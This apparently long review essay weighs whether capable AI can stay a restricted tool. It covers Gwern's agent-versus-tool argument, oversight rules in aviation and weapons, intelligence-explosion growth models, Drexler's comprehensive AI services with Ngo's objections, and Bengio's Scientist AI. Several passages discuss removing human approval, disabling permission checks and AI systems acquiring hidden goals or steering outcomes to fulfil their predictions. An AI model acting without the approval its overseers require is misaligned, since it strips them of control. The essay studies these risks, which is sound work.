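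The claim therefore applies much more strongly to a ban on learning by action than to a ban on acting in the world. A developer who can simulate the field, as with games, mathematics and much of programming, can train an agent in the simulation and release it as a tool. Where no good simulation exists, as with the effects of a drug or the reactions of customers, a system that runs its own trials has an advantage. YouTube's engineers, for example, switched from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to a method that learns from the later effects of its recommendations. One of them said the change produced the site's largest single launch improvement in two years.

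### The proof that an agent can always match a tool

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only answer questions, and it can also take other actions. Extra options cannot make the best choice worse, and they make it better whenever an action helps.

This is correct about the best choice, but a real system may not make it. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn not to act where acting does not help, and must plan far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments. An accounting program that can change the ledger as well as answer questions about it may wrongly change a correct entry. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raised a similar objection in early 2026. According to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*, he said that frontier systems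 were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense.

The proof also depends on what counts as better. Suppose acting without approval saves a firm $2 an order, but one order in 100,000 causes a $1 million loss that a reviewer would have prevented. Over 100,000 orders, the agent does better than the tool on all but one, but the firm ends up $800,000 worse off. If a court adds damages, the loss is larger. A score that covers only speed and accuracy on the job omits these losses and any harm to people outside the firm.

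Some industries accept such losses. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. High-frequency traders still did not go back to approving orders by hand, because the time saved was worth more to them than the protection.

Finally, the proof assumes that an unused option is harmless, but having one can make an agent less useful. A customer may let a program read her bank records only because it cannot move her money. She might refuse access to a program that could move money, even if it never did, and that program would then give worse advice because it had less information about her finances.

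### Byrnes's reply

Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* answered the competition argument. He agreed that people would have an incentive to build agents, but thought this made oracles a better place to stop. He assumed throughout that researchers could build a safe and capable oracle. In 2022 he added a note that the essay contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking, but its arguments are still worth considering.

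Byrnes's best point is that the competition argument applies to every safe design. An agent that avoids large side effects will achieve less than one that doesn't, so somebody will always be tempted to remove the safeguard. If so, society must at some point agree not to build the most powerful AI it can. Byrnes thought society might as well do so at the oracle stage, when it could already use AI to develop new technology and think more clearly about its decisions.

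Byrnes also thought an agreement would be easier to keep at the oracle stage. A rogue employee could stop an agent from asking permission by changing its settings, whereas turning an oracle into an agent would take more work. He admitted that this barrier was probably "not that high", and if the oracle is good enough, the extra work may only be writing a short loop of code. His proposed rule, that AGIs could do nothing except display pixels on a screen, was simpler than most, and he thought outside auditors might be able to check it.

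Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the 2015 survey, replied that keeping a person technically in the loop might make little difference in practice. He also questioned how anyone would decide which systems the rule covered. A company that had profited from each upgrade to its software would insist that the next one was still narrow AI, especially if a competitor was about to make the same upgrade. Byrnes wanted to allow narrow robots and other automated systems, but said he was not sure exactly how to distinguish them from AGI. The rule therefore states what an AGI may do without clearly defining AGI. Governments could avoid this vagueness by applying the rule to every system above some measurable size, but this would also ban some harmless agents.

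Byrnes also answered that people could use an oracle's advice to build a stronger oracle, and so keep up with agents. This may work against a rival whose system is more intelligent, but it does not help against a rival who is winning because its system can give orders without anyone's approval.

### Where people have stayed in charge

Gwern conceded that law and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but insisted that the pressure would always be there. Airliners have been under such pressure for years. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* describes an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while its two pilots held their hands over the controls. European rules still require at least two pilots on large commercial aeroplanes.

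Manufacturers have explored whether one pilot could fly the cruise while the other rests. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, managed a research project on the idea, with surveys, workshops and simulator experiments. The researchers concluded that a level of safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with present cockpits. A lone pilot might fall ill or doze off, would have nobody to cross-check decisions, and would need to use the toilet. EASA may reconsider if better cockpits are first proven with two pilots aboard.

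American regulators recently tightened a similar rule for business jets. The Federal Aviation Administration withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two (Godlewski 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Single-pilot flights had twice the accident rate of two-pilot flights. The agency also found falsified records and improper training, and denied or rescinded the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers, so bad training may explain some of the difference in accident rates.

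These rules apply to all operators, so no airline loses business to a rival with one pilot. Anyone who wants to remove a pilot has to prove that doing so is safe, and unions campaign against the change, as in the ITF's *Safety Starts With 2*. But the temptation is also weaker than in trading. A second pilot costs a salary but does not slow the aeroplane, so removing one would bring a speed gain close to zero under Amdahl's formula. The autopilot also already acts on its own for much of the flight. Aviation is therefore good evidence that law can keep a person supervising an automated system for a long time against pressure to cut costs, but weak evidence that people would keep an advanced AI as a pure tool where speed decides who wins.

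Weapons operate at high speed, and no regulator oversees all the competitors. A 2023 U.S. Department of Defense directive requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each shot. Even so, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a rapid update to the directive. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the update sped up fielding or cut back testing or human judgment. A Senate committee's draft bill would write the existing phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

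The same department has pressured a supplier that kept a restriction. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon pushed four leading AI companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Rosen (2026) notes that on 4 March the Pentagon formally told Anthropic it was a supply chain risk, a step the Pentagon had never taken against an American firm.

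The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its mission of building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". An unmanned drone can still have a pilot on the ground, so the plan does not by itself take people out of decisions to fire. But the air force has struggled to recruit and keep enough drone pilots, as Gwern noted, and a force with many thousands of cheap drones could hardly give each one its own pilot.

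Genewein and colleagues discuss a theory that competitive pressure eventually overrides regulation, because states that adopt powerful technologies survive and expand while those that refuse lose influence. The theory describes selection among states over long periods, so it gives a reason to doubt that one country's restriction would last indefinitely, but it cannot predict whether the restriction would last two years or thirty.

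## Fast and slow views of AI research done by restricted AI

Competition can make people want a general system, but they still have to find out how to build one. A restricted AI might do that research for them, and a company can run many copies day and night. Even a program that does only AI research could, in principle, develop every capability it lacks.

### Machines that design machines

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow.

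Good's machine is already fully general, so taken literally, his argument starts after the restricted stage has ended. But the argument relies only on the machine's ability to design AI. A system that designed AI better than any person but was very bad at law and cooking could start the same process if some of its designs were for broader systems.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as a series of premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. If there is AI, he argued, there will be AI+ "soon after", and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after that. Each premise has the proviso "absent defeaters". Defeaters include disasters, a decision not to build the next machine, and active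 prevention by others. Chalmers was therefore arguing about how quickly AI would advance if nobody restricted it, not predicting that restrictions would fail.

Chalmers's "soon after" relies on the claim that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately more intelligent machine. As evidence, he argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Turing worked at the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. One early success cannot show that the proportion will hold through many generations of machines. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such systems. This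 second objection has less force against a restricted AI built specifically for design. Chalmers noted that the argument would work equally well with another self-amplifying ability in place of intelligence, but such a loop guarantees only more of that ability.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the rate at which a system improves as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort applied to the system, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The equation is true by definition, so people who disagree about speed disagree about how effort and difficulty change as the system improves.

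### A company that improves its own tools

In his 2008 blog post *Fund UberTool?*, the economist Robin Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists. A company has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to sell little more than a few minor patents and to use its main improvements on its own tools, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

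He was doubtful because tools have always helped people make tools. Bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. A single firm would also have to improve faster than all other firms combined, while buying its electricity and machinery from them.

Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, partly to make its own engineers better at building such tools. Engelbart's work changed computing, but his laboratory never came close to dominating the industry. Yudkowsky replied that the mouse sped up only a small part of the engineers' work and did not improve their brains, whereas an AI that improves AI improves the part that does the thinking. Yudkowsky is right that the two cases differ, but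 this answers Hanson only if thinking is what limits the pace of research.

Like UberTool, today's AI companies use their own models to build the next ones, but they also sell access to them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this second feedback loop, in which higher output can pay for more computers and data. A company that sells access may therefore get past shortages that would stop one that keeps its models to itself. But its customers also gain from each improvement, which makes it harder for the company to get ahead of the rest of the economy.

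### When the loop speeds up

Whether the feedback speeds up or dies away depends on a fairly simple calculation. Its usual form comes from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains. Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given computer can do, and let *R* be research effort. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*ᵃ × *A*⁻ᵇ

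Here *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if *a* is 1, but *a* is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

While people do the research, *R* depends on how many of them a company hires. Suppose AI takes over all the research on a fixed set of computers. Each doubling of *A* then lets the owner run twice as many equally good AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

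growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*ᵃ⁻ᵇ

Each doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before, so as software improves, progress speeds up if *a* is larger than *b* and slows down if *a* is smaller. The usual summary is the ratio *r* = *a*/*b*, called the returns to research, which is above 1 when progress speeds up.

This ratio is useful because people can estimate it before any AI does research. If efficiency and human effort have both grown steadily, the first equation implies that *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, or the number of times efficiency doubles each time effort doubles.

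The table assumes that *b* is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First three doublings together | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 16 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 7.4 months | 39 months | 22 months | 182 months |

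Ten doublings take three years if *r* is 1.2 and fifteen years if it is 0.7. For three doublings, the difference is about six months. Whether *r* is above 1 therefore matters a great deal for how far AI eventually gets beyond people. It matters much less for how soon a nearly general system becomes general, which depends more on the size of the remaining gap and the length of the first doubling.

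The pace also depends on the sizes of *a* and *b*, not just their ratio. In the first row, *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 1. If they were 0.3 and 0.25, *r* would still be 1.2, but ten doublings would take about 52 months because extra researchers would add less, even though each improvement would make the next one only slightly harder.

### The fast case

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give the best-known argument for the fast view in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine an AI that can do every task in AI research and hold the number of computers fixed to see whether better software alone could keep progress speeding up.

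They first point out that training a leading model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same machines to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and probably millions within a few years. They acknowledge that the first such system might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people until efficiency improved.

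To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson looked at fields where researchers had measured both progress and effort. The research group Epoch AI found a central value of 1.4 for computer vision (range 0.8 to 2.4). Its central values were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data a game-playing system needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Allowing for new abilities and for improvements made after training, Eth and Davidson put *r* at roughly 1 to 4, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of computers would be fixed. The threshold of 1 is well inside that range.

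Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, worked through the adjustments one at a time. They began with the computer vision figure:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training as well | 4 |
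| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no larger machines to design for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their range for the final figure is 0.4 to 3.6. Several steps are close to guesses. The first doubling, for example, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5.

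They then simulated what would happen if a company replaced each of its researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assumed that software progress would immediately become between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including gains from new computers, so three years of progress requires about six years' worth of software improvements. They thought AI progress would not be compressed thirtyfold without a radically new approach to AI.

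Much of the speed in these results comes from the initial jump. They assume that software had been doubling every three months, so six years of improvements is 24 doublings. After an eightfold jump, each doubling would take about 11 days, and all 24 would take nine months even if *r* were exactly 1. If *r* stayed at 0.7, with their median value for *a*, the 24 doublings would take about two and a half years. Progress could therefore still be fast even if it did not keep accelerating.

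Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a newer, faster estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They calculate that AI progress could reach ten times today's pace about 17 months after full automation, if nothing else slowed it. Eth and Davidson are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check on their argument.

The 17-month figure is best read as a fast scenario. The calculation behind it uses average values of 1.40 for *a* and 1.01 for *b*. An *a* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's theory, by contrast, extra researchers get in one another's way and *a* is at most 1. Davidson and Houlden's median for *a* is 0.3. If *a* were 0.3 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take about six years and 40 doublings, by which time the software might have reached its physical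 limits.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad first replies that anyone who expects AI to improve at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude needs correspondingly strong evidence, because very few things grow this way for long, and those that do usually stop. For example, a 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026.

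He then compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Even clever AI researchers would face this problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

His most relevant example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep up this pace rose about eighteenfold. These figures imply a high *r*, even though the rise in effort seems to strongly support the slow view. Research effort doubled a little over four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which gives an *r* of about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar values for hardware. This estimate somewhat overstates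 the return to research, because part of the extra effort was spending on equipment, which the software loop holds fixed. Still, the example shows that ideas can become much harder to find without slowing a loop down. The loop slows only if difficulty grows faster than the supply of researchers, and the growth model already accounts for both.

It is harder to answer Thorstad's point that in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in performance. If research ability behaves the same way, doubling software efficiency may produce far less than twice as much useful research. But Ord observes that the standard chess rating is logarithmic, and that the same chess programs improved exponentially on another natural scale, the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has established which scale is right for measuring AI research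 ability, so past performance curves cannot show whether progress would speed up.

Transistors are also approaching physical limits, at only about ten times the width of an atom, and Thorstad suspects that some basic algorithms are close to optimal. Davidson and Houlden reply that the human brain learns to do expert work with perhaps a ten-thousandth of the computation they expect will be needed to train the first fully automated AI researcher. Adding their guesses about how far the brain falls short of the ideal, they estimate that software could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion. The upper figure is little more than speculation, but ten doublings require only a thousandfold improvement, so such limits would probably not prevent a fast step from a restricted AI to AGI.

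Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will soon surpass people by several orders of magnitude, which is a much bigger step than the one from restricted AI to AGI. He accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". If AGI is that close, the restricted stage could be short even if much of his argument is correct.

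### Experiments need computers

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which require computers. If a million researchers were added without more computers, they might spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as computers.

Suppose labour and computing are equally important to research, and a company multiplies its labour by 100 without adding any computing. If either could fully replace the other, research would speed up about 50 times. With an elasticity of 1, it would speed up ten times. With an elasticity of one half, its speed would not quite double, however much more labour the company added, so the feedback loop would stop almost immediately.

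Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models produced opposite results. In the baseline model, labour can replace computing quite easily. The other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and in that model labour can hardly replace computing at all. Chan and colleagues accept that a software-only explosion would be impossible if that assumption is right.

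According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year for a decade, or about a millionfold. With an elasticity of one half, that growth would at most have doubled the pace of research at a company with a constant staff, which is hard to believe. This counts against a low elasticity in the baseline model, where a computation is equally useful at any scale. It doesn't count against Whitfill and Wu's second model, because a leading company's largest experiments also came to need far more computing, so the number it could run rose much less.

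The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before an experiment runs, and stop it once the answer is clear. But some of the best ideas work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains otherwise, so a laboratory limited to small experiments might have overlooked it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the net effect of such considerations as unclear.

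How computing is treated can alone determine whether the estimate of *r* is above or below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, but the ranges were very wide, and one ran from 0.38 to 2.7. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they also made an estimate from data on AI laboratories, in which computing accounted for two-thirds of the research input. Since the loop multiplies only labour, this cut the returns to about a third and put *r* below 1. Davidson and Houlden allowed for the same problem by reducing the returns from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three instead, the rest of their method would have given an *r* of about 0.5.

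Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an Epoch argument that even if labour and computing are complements, software could improve for a while before a shortage of computing became serious. Nobody has a good estimate of how long that would be. Ho and Whitfill propose finding out directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. This would be more informative than fitting another curve to old data, since staff and computers have grown together for as long as there are records.

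### How long each round takes

Equations of this kind treat improvement as continuous, but software improves in rounds. Somebody designs a change, trains a system with it and uses that system to work on the next change. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that growth can approach infinity within a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it remains finite at every date.

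A large training run can take three months or more. If every improvement required one, a company would get at most four rounds a year, however many AI researchers it ran. Eth and Davidson reply that the company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, the next system's run could be a third as long and still use ten times as much effective computing. Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled, and their results hardly changed. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, though nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

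Ord thinks it very unlikely that all these delays can shrink indefinitely. He expects progress to go through something like a series of phases, speeding up as machines replace people, settling into a fast but steady exponential once the rounds are as short as possible, and finally leveling off. This rules out the most extreme scenarios, such as Bostrom's 18 months to infinity, but it is compatible with Davidson and Houlden's 60% scenario, because a laboratory could move from human speed to machine speed only once and still reach AGI on the way.

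Genewein and colleagues also expect an S-shaped curve and say that nobody knows where it will begin to flatten. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI. Because these can operate together, progress could still be fast even if the feedback loop from AI improving AI is weak. They estimate that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms already increase effective computing power about tenfold a year, without any intelligence explosion.

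The frictions they discuss could slow several routes at once. High-quality data may run out, investors may increase their spending more slowly, and current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. More advanced systems may also need much more computing to run, so a company could run fewer AI researchers than it expected. Their most basic uncertainty is how capability responds to computing. If each equal step in capability needs ten times as much computing as the last, tenfold annual growth in computing adds one step a year. If capability grows in proportion to computing, it grows tenfold each year. They do not claim to know which is closer to the truth.

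### Slow adoption outside the laboratory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give different reasons to expect a slower future. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. Adoption can take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity at first because their owners had to rearrange buildings and jobs around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

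This argument is strong about the economy but weak about how soon somebody builds AGI. An AI company can use a research system on the day it works, without having to persuade a hospital or rebuild a factory. Chan and colleagues add that AI research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and is the work that AI companies understand best. If slow adoption limits only what happens after AGI exists, it doesn't extend the restricted stage.

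Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's points do apply inside the laboratory. They observed that the number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but that it was unclear how much this growth had added to progress. A million automated researchers might likewise produce many minor variations on one fashionable idea. They also think AI often has to learn from real-world use, where mistakes cost money and results arrive slowly. Nobody has a good simulation of a hospital for a system to practise on, and building one might be a long research project.

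Advocates of the fast view answer that automated researchers could look for methods that would let AI learn from less experience, as people do. A medical student, for example, doesn't need to see a million patients. If such methods exist, a large research workforce could find them.

### All the tasks or most of them

Both the fast and the slow estimates of *r* describe what happens after AI has taken over all the research, which a restricted AI may never do. Davidson and Houlden define their system as one that can replace every human researcher at an AI company, and Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence.

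If the restricted AI does 95% of the work and people do the rest, Amdahl's law limits research to 20 times its original speed. Once research reaches that limit, more efficient software no longer speeds it up, while improvements keep getting harder to find. If *a* and *b* are both 1, and a doubling took six months before automation, the first doubling now takes nine days, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The first six take 19 months in total, and the next four take 24 years. If AI did all of the work, with the same exponents, every doubling would take nine days.

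These figures assume that the human share never shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing on the tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. If the loop improves both, it may remove its own bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation can overcome the limits set by the remaining human tasks if it spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research, but they have no data on which tasks will remain hard or how much those tasks will matter.

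Counting every improvement as extra researchers hides this problem. According to the same 2026 paper, this way of counting implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If choosing a promising direction takes judgment that the students lack, hiring a million more of them will not supply it. A restricted AI that wrote and tested code superbly but could not tell which results were worth pursuing would have the same limitation.

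Building a general system raises a further difficulty. Ord describes the standard model as a model of a labour explosion, because it measures how much work AI can do and leaves out whether the AI becomes more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, since the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited computing would let current designs succeed at tasks where nobody has a clean way to score the answers. A system that knows only AI research can check whether its successor trains faster or writes better code, but to check whether it gives sound legal advice, the system needs a test written by somebody who knows the law, or enough legal knowledge to write one itself.

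## The view that capable AI can be kept restricted

A research system that knows no law could still help build a good legal adviser if lawyers, or another AI that knows the law, wrote the tests. No single system would then have to know everything, and a large enough collection of specialists could do all the work people expect of AGI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, built a picture of advanced AI on this idea and called it comprehensive AI services.

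### Many services and no general agent

A service in Drexler's sense performs a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation system, for example, takes in one text, produces another, and then stops. Knowledge of psychology, history or geophysics can improve a translation, so the best possible system might contain more knowledge about the world than any person has. Drexler does not think this would turn it into an agent with plans of its own. If its developers optimize it for quality and efficiency, any computation it uses for something other than translating is wasted.

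One of the services develops new services. Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its operating theatres. The development service would interpret the request, ask the hospital what it meant by "urgent", suggest designs, build and test a scheduler, and upgrade it in response to surgeons' complaints. The finished scheduler would contain no knowledge of how to build AI. Drexler points out that developers already separate learning from doing in this way, since the systems they release normally no longer learn. Not learning after release would be a gap in a system meant to be a general agent, but in Drexler's picture it is how a service works. Where a person would learn an unfamiliar job, a client orders a new service to do it, so the collection as a whole is general even if no single service is.

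This view is compatible with rapid progress in AI. Drexler argues that advances in AI will speed up all human tasks, including whatever people still do in AI research, and so will speed up all of AI research. In 2019 he expected fundamental new ideas to depend on people for some time, but he accepted that the process could approach full automation and become extremely fast. It would never need a general agent, because AI research consists of loosely connected jobs such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and laying out chips. People could guide and monitor basic research from outside without slowing it down. They would be more closely involved in developing applications, mainly to find out what clients want.

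Drexler therefore grants that the know-how carries over, that the remaining work could go quickly, and that superhuman services would make it possible to build AGI agents, including dangerous ones. But he denies that people would have much reason to build them, because a client who can already order any service she likes would gain very little from an agent that keeps rewriting itself and would take on a lot of risk.

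Drexler also rejects the assumption that the result would be a single general system. This changes the argument's conclusion less than it might seem to, because the complete set of services could do everything that defines AGI, and the subtitle of his report calls it general intelligence. He is much closer to those who expect full general capability to follow soon than to those who expect a long restricted stage.

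Drexler answers the competition argument by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. He agrees that the need for speed in markets and on battlefields can push people to hand tactical decisions to machines. But strategic decisions leave more time, and their quality matters more than their speed. A system able to make an excellent strategic decision could instead present several excellent options, and Drexler expects senior people to keep the choice for themselves. For instance, a shipping company might let software reroute a vessel around a storm, while its board takes a month to decide whether to buy ten more ships.

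### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, agreed with part of it. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) thought services might well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs long before any one system could do everything. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. But he thought Drexler faced a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

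One problem is that many jobs do not divide neatly. While Ngo wrote his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He doubted whether modules that people specify and understand could work as well as the structure a system develops in training, though he did not object to modules in general.

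Many jobs also draw on the same abilities, so training a separate service for each job is expensive. Suppose 1,000 services cost $10 million each to train, and $9.9 million of that goes to teaching each one the same language skills and everyday facts. Training them separately costs $10 billion, while training the common part once and adding 1,000 specialties costs about $110 million. A developer who starts from the common part can also add a new specialty quickly. Ngo thought a developer who could do that would have something very like the AGI people originally worried about.

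Somebody also has to combine the services. A service that could assemble the others for any new task would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to follow a plan for months, so it would be neither narrow nor brief. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build this coordinating service out of bounded services too. In that case, they would disagree about how well such a divided system could compete, which neither could measure in 2019.

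Ngo also doubted that people would stay in charge of strategy. A company has no reason to employ a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's advice or on another AI's execution of it. Its owners might merge these AI services into a system that makes the decisions and tell it to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. That concession weakens Drexler's case, which depends on people having little motive to build such a system. Chief executives would like to keep their authority, but shareholders can replace them.

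Developers have since moved in the direction Ngo expected. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, still agrees with much of the report but finds that it neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many jobs. The essay describes an earlier impression, formed from reading the report, that each task in the economy would have its own model trained from scratch. A comment on the essay goes further and describes a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unit.

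Drexler has a fair answer to this. He defined a service by what it does, not how it is built, and he allowed for services with very broad knowledge. One foundation model could translate, schedule operations and draft contracts, and each of these would still be a bounded service. But the model itself would not be restricted. Even if its owner used it only for translation, it could probably schedule operations if the owner asked.

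Drexler also argues that a society that had already prepared with superhuman security services might be able to contain even a superintelligent agent that came later. Summarizing this view, Ngo adds that services could help governments coordinate and watch for anyone building such an agent, provided the governments had the political will. Ngo himself would not rely on that. He expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually because the agents' internal structure would be more efficient.

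### An AI that explains but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, would keep an AI system broad but remove its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts include estimates of uncertainty.

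Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient will recover within a week on a certain drug. The world model finds two theories that fit the symptoms, a bacterial infection (70% probable) and a viral one (30%). On the drug, 90% of patients with the bacterial infection recover within a week, compared with 20% of those with the viral one. The inference machine combines both theories and outputs 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. A system that used only the likelier theory would output 90%.

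The proposal is partly an answer to Yudkowsky's old objection that a powerful oracle must already contain an agent. Bengio and his co-authors think today's models pick up hidden goals in two ways, and they try to block both. The first is imitation, because a language model learns to continue human writing, including that of people who lie, scheme and want to stay alive. To counter this, the developers of Scientist AI would first relabel the data, a step they call contextualization. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running a program would be labeled as facts, and nearly everything else as a record of who said what and when. If someone writes on a web page that the earth is flat, the system learns that somebody wrote this and has to work out for itself how likely the claim is to be true.

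The second way is reward for results. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop the design, illustrates the danger with a footballer. A player in Brazil's World Cup team could make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly on purpose. To remove this incentive, the developers would train the system only on a fixed set of data, and no part of the training would depend on what its predictions cause. They would not even choose between two versions of the system by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, but they would add any outcomes worth learning from to the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations.

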